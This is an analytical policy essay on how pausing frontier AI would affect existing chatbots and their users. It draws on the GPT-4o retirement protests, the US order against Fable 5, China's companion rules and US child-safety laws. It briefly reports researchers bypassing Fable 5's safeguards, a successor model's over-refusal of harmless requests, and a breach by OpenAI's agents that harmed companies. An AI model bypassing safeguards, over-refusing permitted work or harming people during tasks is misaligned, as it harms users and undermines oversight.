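A data-centre moratorium could affect existing chatbots more than a pause on training would, because companies use data centres both to train models and to run them. The moratorium would leave finished data centres running but stop companies from adding to them, even as more people used chatbots. Gizmodo reported in March that the large technology companies expected to spend at least $700 billion on AI infrastructure and development in 2026.

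ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between February and September 2026. If OpenAI had served them all with the same chips, computing capacity per user would have fallen by about a quarter. It could have tightened usage limits, raised prices or moved free users to a smaller model in response. More efficient software could have made up some or all of the difference, but people increasingly give chatbots long tasks, which need much more computation than a single answer.

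The moratorium would not stop companies from training frontier models on the chips they already have. In the U.S. Senate's draft (2026) of the bill, Sanders quoted the 2023 letter's call for a pause on training, but the bill lets companies decide how to divide their chips between training and serving customers. A company worried about its rivals might prioritize training its next model and let its current one run more slowly. Users could then get worse service without much slowdown in frontier development.

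A pause on training would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would free chips for inference. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes requiring this shift by law. As a stopgap, the government would make companies use all their computing capacity to serve outside users, leaving none for improving models. Later it could require them to use, for example, 70% for outside users and 25% for safety work with published code and results. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance.

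If a company uses 40% of its capacity to serve customers, the 70% rule would give those customers 1.75 times as much capacity, and the 100% rule would give them 2.5 times as much. ChatGPT might then have looser usage limits and faster answers during a pause than before it. The actual gain depends on how companies divide their chips, which they seldom disclose, and on whether their training chips are equally good at inference.

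Limits on frontier AI could lower or raise chatbot prices. A company that could not train new models would save the cost of training, and rivals with equally good models would have to compete on price. But investors who had accepted losses on today's chatbots in the hope of owning a much stronger model might stop covering those losses. A company could then raise subscription fees or end its free version. These changes would happen more slowly than a sudden ban but could matter more to the many people who use chatbots without paying.

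Monitoring would also impose some burdens. MIRI would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone running a chatbot on a home computer would be far below the limit, but a hospital with its own AI servers might have to move them. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the chips. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

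MIRI acknowledges that keeping so many chips would make it easier for a country to break the agreement quickly. If governments shut the chips down instead, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade to replace them. MIRI prefers to keep the chips, partly so that people can keep using existing models. A government that trusted the inspections less might prefer to shut them down, and chatbots would then become scarce even though they were legal.

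PauseAI's longer-term ideas could have a similar but slower effect. PauseAI (2024) suggested considering limits on improvements in computer chips and on the publication of techniques that make models more efficient to run. Both limits are meant to prevent someone from eventually building a superintelligence cheaply. They would also make the cost of running ordinary chatbots fall more slowly.

### Whether people would miss a better chatbot

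Critics of the promise that people can keep their chatbots say people also expect better ones. A subscriber used to frequent new models may feel that the subscription includes the next one. In the earlier example, a person who expected an upgrade worth $5 a month needed a considerably stronger safety case to accept its delay than a person who didn't.

This loss depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. A six-week delay would cost that person about $7.50. If development instead stopped for five years, and each year without progress added another $5 a month to the value of what they were missing, they would lose $900 in total. In the fifth year, the missing upgrades would be worth $25 a month to them, more than the $20 a month they valued the chatbot they kept.

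That calculation assumes that people know what they are missing, which depends on whether other countries pause too. If every country paused, nobody could try the better chatbot, and people might gradually stop expecting it. If only the United States paused, Americans could see better foreign models arrive. Mittal predicts that they would switch to Chinese ones, so America would use as much AI as before but depend on China for it. Americans would still have chatbots, but they would be reminded daily that a pause was holding back their own country's products. A national pause could therefore lose support among users faster than an international one.

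People who favour a slower pace can offer users something while they wait for new models. Lifland and colleagues' rule would give them more use of the current models, and Amodei promised in September that under a slower pace "progress will still seem fast". His promise fits his own plan, which delays new models by months, but it would be untrue of MIRI's. Whether higher usage limits would make up for a missing upgrade probably depends on the user. Someone who often runs out of messages might prefer the higher limits, but a scientist stuck on a problem that current models can't solve would not.

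### Which proposals leave chatbots alone

The 2023 letter and Amodei's waiting period are the least likely to affect existing chatbots. The letter exempted systems already on sale and asked for a pause of only six months, and the waiting period would let companies sell even their new models. The superintelligence statement would not affect existing chatbots as written, but a treaty based on it might. Amodei's other proposals are more likely to affect them, because a regulator that could reverse a release could withdraw a chatbot people already use.

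MIRI's agreement would keep today's models legal, but they would slowly fall out of date, perhaps for decades. Campaigners can accurately tell users that they would keep their current chatbot, but not that nothing about it would change. PauseAI's promise is similar if its deployment rule exempts models already in use.

Sanders and Casar's announcement is too vague to support the claim that limits on frontier AI would leave existing chatbots unaffected, since it does not specify which models count as advanced or whether companies could keep changing old ones. The data-centre moratorium does not fit the claim well either, because users could face higher prices and tighter usage limits while training continued. The 2023 draft treaty would plainly contradict the claim if governments set the threshold low enough to cover models already in use.

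Legislators could protect current chatbots with a few lines that exempt models released before a certain date, allow companies to repair them, and apply any later cut in the threshold only to new training. They would probably also need an exception to the exemption for released models that turned out to be dangerous, and users might reasonably ask who would decide which models those were.

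## What users did when chatbots were withdrawn or changed

Companies and governments have already withdrawn chatbots, or parts of them, that people were using. OpenAI retired a well-loved model, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two new ones, and Chinese companies closed custom companions when a new rule took effect. People's reactions to these losses are better evidence than their answers to polls about hypothetical ones.

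### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from its consumer apps at the same time. The loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in an online question session with the OpenAI team, according to Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that for some users the loss was mainly professional, because the change disrupted how they worked.

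Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. Many of the protesters, who used the hashtag #keep4o, kept posting after the model returned. In September they found that ChatGPT sometimes switched to a different model during emotional conversations, even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had promised plenty of notice, and campaigners thought 15 days was far too little. They protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

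The February protest against GPT-4o's retirement failed, although it was larger on X than the successful protest in August. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, which affected far fewer people. In August, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for everyone without warning. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, OpenAI (2026) reported, and the company had made its newer models warmer in response to the earlier complaints.

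Campaigners objected that the 0.1% figure included hundreds of millions of free users, who could not select GPT-4o, and that the automatic switching had driven people away from the model. Both objections are reasonable, but the share was small even among subscribers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, and 0.1% of them is 900,000. At most that many people chose GPT-4o on a given day, because fewer people use ChatGPT in a day than in a week. The company passed 100 million paying subscribers later that year. If it had half that number in February, at most 1.8% of them were choosing GPT-4o on a given day.

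Only some of those people protested publicly. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 22,000 signatures, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. That is about one signature for every 41,000 weekly users.

### Practical reliance and attachment

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 13% expressed practical reliance, such as using GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment, such as calling it a friend. Both figures include the 6.3% that expressed both. Roughly two-thirds expressed neither.

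One creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". The professional could probably adapt to GPT-5 after some lost work, but the second user could not get Rui back from any other model, however capable.

This difference may explain why attachment was twice as common as practical reliance in the protest, even though most people use chatbots mainly for practical purposes. People who could switch had less reason to keep posting, so the protest probably overrepresents users with no good substitute. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

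Wu's study covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned its personalised help or the history of working with it. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, and the checks on its accuracy are still preliminary, so small differences between these shares may not be reliable.

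Researchers disagree about how much the protesters were responding to the product's quality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps supports treating the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The #keep4o campaign's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) cites automatically scored tests in which GPT-5.2 refused 17.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o. Both accounts could be right, since someone may grieve for a model and also find its replacement worse.

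The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered too. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights or consent (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", 51.6% used that language. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

Lai presents this as an association, not proof that losing a choice caused the protest. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), however, cites the figures as evidence that someone denied a choice is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai studied only posts that already carried the hashtag, so the figures cannot show what makes a person join. They do give some reason to think people would resent a restraint less if they had warning and could keep an older model.

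### Keep4o and the law

Keep4o users mostly blamed OpenAI. Almost half of the replies in Lai's sample were addressed to Altman or the company. In Wu's larger sample, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of posts with a specific demand, and asked for continued access to GPT-4o in 42%.

Many campaigners also wanted the government to intervene against OpenAI. In their February press release, they asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate the company for misleading its customers. Their European guide explains how subscribers can complain under a directive that requires companies to give notice of significant changes to a digital service and let customers cancel for free. Two researchers surveyed 645 users and prepared the findings for the justice departments of California and Delaware, according to the #Keep4o Community's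 *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026). The movement also appears in a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a Google developer forum post against retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These users lost a chatbot they cared about and asked for more regulation of AI companies. But they wanted rules that would protect their access, and such rules could conflict with those meant to prevent a disaster. If courts gave subscribers a strong right to keep a model, for example, a regulator might find it harder to withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous.

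Some of their demands were explicitly for looser safety measures. The press release called for a "Safety Waiver", which would presumably let users opt out of the automatic switching. In Wu's sample, 21% of posts with a demand opposed the ways OpenAI had changed or restricted the model's behaviour, including through safety mechanisms. Campaigners also wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's parameters so that anyone could run it, which would mean that nobody could take the model away, including a government with good reason to.

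The dispute also gave users reasons to distrust appeals to safety. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and campaigners accused it of using safety as an excuse for a business decision. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Wu notes that Roon later signed "Pacing the Frontier". A Keep4o user who noticed the connection could easily conclude that people who want to slow AI also look down on those who rely on it. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether users reached that conclusion.

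In May, Keep4o campaigners also proposed that subscribers pay extra for a "Legacy Tier" with a daily usage limit and a GPT-4o that never changed. They pointed out that OpenAI would need to pay only for inference, since a frozen model needs no training. A company could still offer such a tier under most proposals to slow frontier AI, including a pause on training.

OpenAI has not brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT, but it has given users more notice of some later retirements. In May it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 after 30 days and o3 after 90, according to its release notes. OpenAI did not say in the notes whether the GPT-4o protests influenced the longer notice.

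### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either one. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

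Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few of them could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days, though some had probably relied on Claude for much longer and welcomed a better version.

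The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same flaws. It blamed a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

Researchers signed open letters asking for the models back, and on June 18 House members from both parties asked the government for its legal justification, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). That request does not mean they opposed AI rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the dispute ended, the company called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules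 would also protect Anthropic from another sudden order. In its two statements, Anthropic apologised to customers or thanked them for their patience but, unlike Uber, did not ask its customers to contact lawmakers.

Some organisations got access back before the general public did. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

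Fable 5 came back with an extra filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged harmless programming requests more often, which was already a common complaint about the model. Anthropic sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so programmers may still get an answer, but not from the model they chose. Like the seat-belt device that American drivers hated, the filter is a safety measure that people notice every day.

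Two surveys from around this time show no sign that the shutdown turned people against restraining AI. The share who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly barely changed between the start of June and late July, and heavy AI users were no less likely to want more regulation in Annenberg's summer survey than in the spring. These are weak tests, because neither question mentioned the shutdown and most respondents had probably never used Fable 5. YouGov's July figure also followed news of the OpenAI breach, which could have hidden a small backlash.

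### How business customers fared

According to OpenAI's help pages, business customers and universities could keep using GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until April 3. Ordinary subscribers had lost it seven weeks earlier. Wu argues that large organisations can often protect themselves from such changes through contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small companies usually can't.

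During the Anthropic shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advised AI developers and their customers to prepare for future disruption by considering whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). After the models returned, McCann (2026) warned companies in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal.

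A company that loses a model can rewrite its contracts or split its work between suppliers without saying anything in public, so the number of posts and petitions is a poor measure of how much businesses would resist a restraint. Their dependence might lead them to prefer predictable rules, since a company can plan for a 60-day safety test but not for an order that takes effect at once.

### Losing a companion

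In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app. Research that Lai summarises found that users felt grief and betrayal and saw the removal as an ethical question rather than a routine update. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

China's new rule affected far more people. On April 10, 2026, five government agencies published measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on July 15. Their official aims include healthy development of these services, national security and protecting people's rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the measures target emotional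 dependency itself, whether or not a chatbot says anything harmful.

On the day the rule took effect, the country's two largest AI platforms, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down their custom persona features, which millions of people had used. Just Security reports that users had only ten days' notice. People had used the feature to create romantic partners, role-play characters and study tutors, according to Quartz (2026).

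According to *Loving Something Unsupervised*, an essay that draws on reports by The Economist, Bloomberg and the news agency AFP, Doubao let users read their old conversations until October 15, but Qwen began permanently deleting its personas, with no way for users to export them. A 27-year-old woman in Zhejiang province quit her job when she learned that she would lose her companion, which she told The Economist had been "a lover, a friend and family". Many others posted farewells.

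It is harder to tell whom Chinese users blamed. The government made the rule, but the companies decided to close the feature instead of redesigning it. Criticising the government in public is also risky in China, so someone who was angry about the rule might post only about how much they missed their companion.

The companies removed study tutors along with romantic partners, so they may have gone further than the rule required. Anthropic certainly went further than the US order when it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. In both cases the company chose the quickest way to comply, and more people lost access than the government intended. If a law banned only frontier models with certain dangerous abilities, a cautious company might likewise withdraw any model it was unsure about.

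### Strong reactions and large numbers

The strongest reported reactions came from people who had lost a particular companion. Many more people lost access to Fable 5, but they had used it for only three days and could return to the Claude model they had been using the week before.

| Change | Who acted | What users lost | What they could still use | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | The company | Erotic role-play | The rest of the app | No reliable figure |
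| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | An established model | GPT-5 | Potentially all ChatGPT users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | The same model, after its return | Newer ChatGPT models | At most 900,000 on a given day |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government, then Anthropic | A three-day-old model | Older Claude models | Available to hundreds of millions |
| Custom personas in China, July 2026 | The Chinese government, then ByteDance and Alibaba | Companions, tutors and characters | The platforms' ordinary chatbots | Millions |

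None of these people lost access to all chatbots, so the table cannot show how the public would react if a government shut down every chatbot. After the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to a study that Lai cites. Others grieved as if their companion had died, because they thought it could exist only in that app. If every service closed, the users who tried to switch would be as badly off as those who grieved, and so would the much larger number of people who use chatbots for work.

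The cases also suggest that people blame whoever seems to have made the decision. Keep4o users blamed OpenAI because it acted on its own. Anthropic told its customers from the first day that the government had ordered the shutdown, and the members of Congress who objected wrote to the government. The government would also order a pause on training, and companies that opposed it could point this out whenever a customer complained about an old model. Companies that supported the pause could help defend it.

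A government may also find it harder than a company to reverse its decision. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August, while the Commerce Department took 18 days to lift an order it had issued without a new law. Congress would normally have to pass another law to end a pause it had enacted, unless the original law set an end date or let an agency end it. Users angry about a pause might therefore have to keep up pressure for much longer than the first Keep4o protesters did.

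### How a pause on training would differ

In all these cases, people lost something they were already using, while companies remained free to train stronger models. A pause on training would let people keep the chatbots they have and stop companies from training stronger ones. The Keep4o protests and the farewells in China are therefore better evidence of how people would react to a product ban, or to a regulator with the power to withdraw products, than of how they would react to a pause.

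The Fable 5 shutdown is the case most like a pause, because customers lost a newer model but kept their older ones. As in the earlier example, someone who valued the better model at an extra $5 a month would have lost about $3 over the 19 days. But customers had already tried the new model, so losing it was probably more annoying than waiting for one they had never seen. They could also expect it back soon, and Anthropic's rivals could keep releasing models in the meantime. In a long pause, customers could not expect the new model soon, and an international pause would stop the rivals too.

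The reasons for the changes were different too. China wanted to prevent emotional dependence, and the US government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI said that few people still used GPT-4o and that it wanted to focus on improving newer models. The argument for a pause is instead that a future model could cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the government should not end their relationship with a chatbot might still want it to prevent a catastrophe.

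The next time a company retires a model, researchers could measure how the retirement affects support for slowing AI. OpenAI's 90-day notice for o3 would have given them time to ask its users about a pause on training and a safety test for new models, then ask again after the retirement. They would also need to survey similar people who used other models, to account for the effect of news during that period. If support for a pause fell by six points among o3 users and two points among the others, the retirement would account for about four points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed equally. Researchers could similarly use Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models to study how users respond to missing an upgrade, which is the loss a pause on training would cause.

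## Public acceptance of child-safety and companion-chatbot rules

American states have begun to change how popular chatbots behave, and very few legislators have voted against the new rules, most of which protect children. Because these rules alter products people already use, they show whether politicians are willing to interfere with chatbots at all.

### What the rules change

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, passed by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must tell people that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise. Most adults would hardly notice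 these rules, but when a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

Teenagers will notice the restrictions in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of its requirements take effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the chatbot by default won't carry over what it learned in earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child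 to rely on them for emotional support.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users of all ages that the chatbot is not human. A new state law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in conversations with minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

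By July, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California has imposed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

The companion app Character.AI went further than these states, though no law required it to. After several lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then ended their access to it in late November, though they could still make stories and videos with its characters.

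Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Other senators have since proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which relies more on safety duties and parental controls (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). The House passed its own children's online safety package by a wide margin in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). None of these bills appears to have become law by the end of October.

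| Measure | Status | What a minor notices | What an adult notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026 | Break reminders, less sexual content | Crisis referrals, occasional notices |
| Character.AI's limits | In force since November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Possibly an age check |
| New York's 2026 law | Starts January 2027 | No flattery or simulated relationship | The same limits until the company checks their age |
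| Adam's Law, California | Mostly starts July 2027 | Time limits, no memory between chats | An age check, or the children's settings |
| GUARD Act, federal | Proposed | No companion chatbots | Age verification |

### Opinion on the rules

Polls on these specific laws are scarce, but adults overwhelmingly agree with the principle behind them. Axios reported that 90% of respondents in the Fathom survey said it was important to verify that AI products for children were safe before anyone used them. Nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI weekly. Even if everyone in the remaining 10% was a weekly user, about 85% of weekly users would still have agreed. However, people who consider this verification important might not support a particular law.

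Heavy users are less worried about children's safety online than other people, though most still expect AI to harm it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 55% of heavy users thought AI would have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, compared with 63% of light users and 66% of non-users. The 11-point gap between heavy users and non-users has a margin of error of 9.5 points by the formula used earlier, so it is probably real. Only 13% of heavy users expected a positive effect.

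Neither survey's published results separate parents from other adults. Age is a rough substitute, since people aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to have children at home. In Annenberg's survey, 60% of that age group expected AI to harm children's safety online, compared with 61% of all adults, so the age data provide no evidence that parents are unusually worried.

The new limits would affect many teenagers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites the nonprofit's estimate that 52% used one at least a few times a month. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer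 Protection's analysis of Adam's Law, cites figures of 24% for at least weekly use and 11% for daily use. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so 11% would be roughly 2.3 million people.

The data that Bay City News cites also put average use of AI chatbots across all ages at 93 minutes a day. A teenager who matched that average would stay within California's daily limit but might reach the one-hour session limit. The heaviest users, who are the most likely to be dependent, would reach both limits.

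Surveys of teenage chatbot use seldom include questions about which limits teenagers would accept. Some may welcome a rule that makes a chatbot less insistent, while others may feel that they are losing a friend. Politicians have little electoral reason to find out, because the limits stop applying to teenagers when they reach voting age.

### Who objected, and what they changed

Most of the organised opposition has come from companies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but also called it "an important step in the right direction" (CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026)). The coalition objected to duties it considered burdensome and overly prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups said the costs would fall hardest on small companies. The Assembly committee's summary names only industry groups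 as opponents, and no organisation of chatbot users.

OpenAI supported the final law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Earlier in the year, it had worked with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, but they dropped the effort after child-safety and civil society groups objected, some of them to OpenAI writing its own rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also sought rules that exempt some of their key products. A law with such exemptions could pass easily because few users would notice it.

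Civil-liberties groups have been divided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech and privacy online, opposed SB 243 in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*. In 2026 the foundation asked Newsom to veto a separate bill that restricted social media for under-16s. Oakland Privacy, another campaign group, wanted Adam's Law to cover adults as well as children.

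Some objections come from people who favour other protections. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective for social media, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. Nearly 100 state bills could also leave companies with conflicting rules.

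Newsom vetoed the strictest of California's bills, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations. ArcaMax reported that Meta opposed the bill, while the state's attorney general and child-safety groups urged Newsom to sign it. Newsom called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. Common Sense Media had already withdrawn its support for SB 243, which Newsom signed, because of exemptions it considered too friendly to industry.

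Legislators amended Adam's Law in both directions. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default and required companies to send every audit to the attorney general. Under the final law, children can keep old conversations, and the attorney general has to ask for an audit and give a reason. The June version also would have required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of serious harm. Under the final law, a company that sees an imminent threat of suicide can instead connect the child directly to a crisis line.

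Yet the rules on attachment became stricter. The final law covers romantic interest, claims of a special relationship and encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally, none of which the June version mentioned. The June version blocked push notifications only at certain hours, while the final law turns them off by default. If legislators had mainly feared opposition from users attached to their chatbots, they would have softened these parts first. Instead, they gave way on reporting and record-keeping, which matter more to companies.

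### What carries over to frontier AI

These laws count against the strongest version of the argument from dependence, which is that politicians won't dare propose anything that users of a popular product might dislike. New York's legislature passed its bill unanimously, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, six days before an election in which she was running, so she evidently did not expect it to lose her votes. The laws also change chatbots that people already have, whereas a pause on training would not.

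Adam's Law also includes some of the requirements that people propose for frontier AI. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and independent auditors will check compliance. Forty-two state attorneys general went further in a December 2025 letter to AI companies, asking for safety tests before release and procedures for recalling chatbots that companies could not stop from producing dangerous flattery or delusions. Voters who are used to these requirements might find similar ones for frontier models less alarming.

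A company can carry out the California assessment itself and then release its chatbot without a regulator's permission. The law doesn't limit how large a model the company trains or how soon it starts on the next one, so someone could fully support the law and still oppose a pause in frontier AI development.

Adults who support these rules also give up very little. If their own chatbot stays the same, even a small benefit to children is enough to justify the rule. The 90% in the Fathom survey may therefore be weak evidence of how people would answer if they expected to lose an upgrade they wanted.

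The harm to children is also much easier to picture. The Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam Raine's mother holding a photograph of her son at the California signing. In New York, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. By contrast, the known victims of the July breach by OpenAI's agents were companies.

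Newsom vetoed a bill that he thought could cut minors off from chatbots, then signed one that limits how minors use them. His decisions suggest that pausing training, which would leave existing chatbots available, is easier to accept than shutting them down. However, he was worried about children's access and did not mention angry adult users.

Child-safety and companion-chatbot rules are popular, but the House and Senate still disagree over how strict they should be. A pause on frontier AI would need Congress far more than these rules do, because a company could escape one state's pause by moving its training to another state. A pause would also face objections about China that hardly arise when a state bans chatbots from flattering children.

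### Age checks on adults

Age checks are a harder test of public acceptance because they burden adults in order to protect children. A company cannot apply special rules to children without working out which users are adults, so adults may have to show an identity document or let software estimate their age from their face. People who confide in a chatbot may be especially reluctant to identify themselves.

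California tries to limit the burden of age checks. A phone or computer will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this signal to handle most checks for chatbots that people use through an app. People who use a browser may need another check. California's draft rules allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor, but do not accept a user's own statement of age. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, and the two states will probably accept mostly the same methods.

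A company that doesn't want to check ages can give everyone the children's protections. Until the company knew that they were adults, adults would have a two-hour daily limit and a chatbot that kept no memory between conversations. For someone who confides in a chatbot, losing that memory could be worse than not getting an upgrade.

New York also protects users whose age a company hasn't checked. Companies must offer at least one way to verify age without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots, although the state has not yet said which products it covers. An adult with an AI companion would have to pass an age check or accept a chatbot that could no longer act like a partner.

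Mistakes in age checks could cause more anger than the checks themselves. About half of the 270 million American adults use chatbots. If every state adopted such a rule and companies wrongly treated 3% of adult users as children, roughly 4 million people would lose features they were entitled to. Most could presumably fix the mistake with a second check, but some would refuse to hand over a document or a photo of their face.

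The closest large-scale evidence comes from Britain, though it concerns pornography and social media more than chatbots. When age checks under the Online Safety Act began in July 2025, many people evaded them with virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. More than 500,000 people, about 1% of British adults, signed a petition to repeal the act. The government refused, and polls found that most people still supported the checks.

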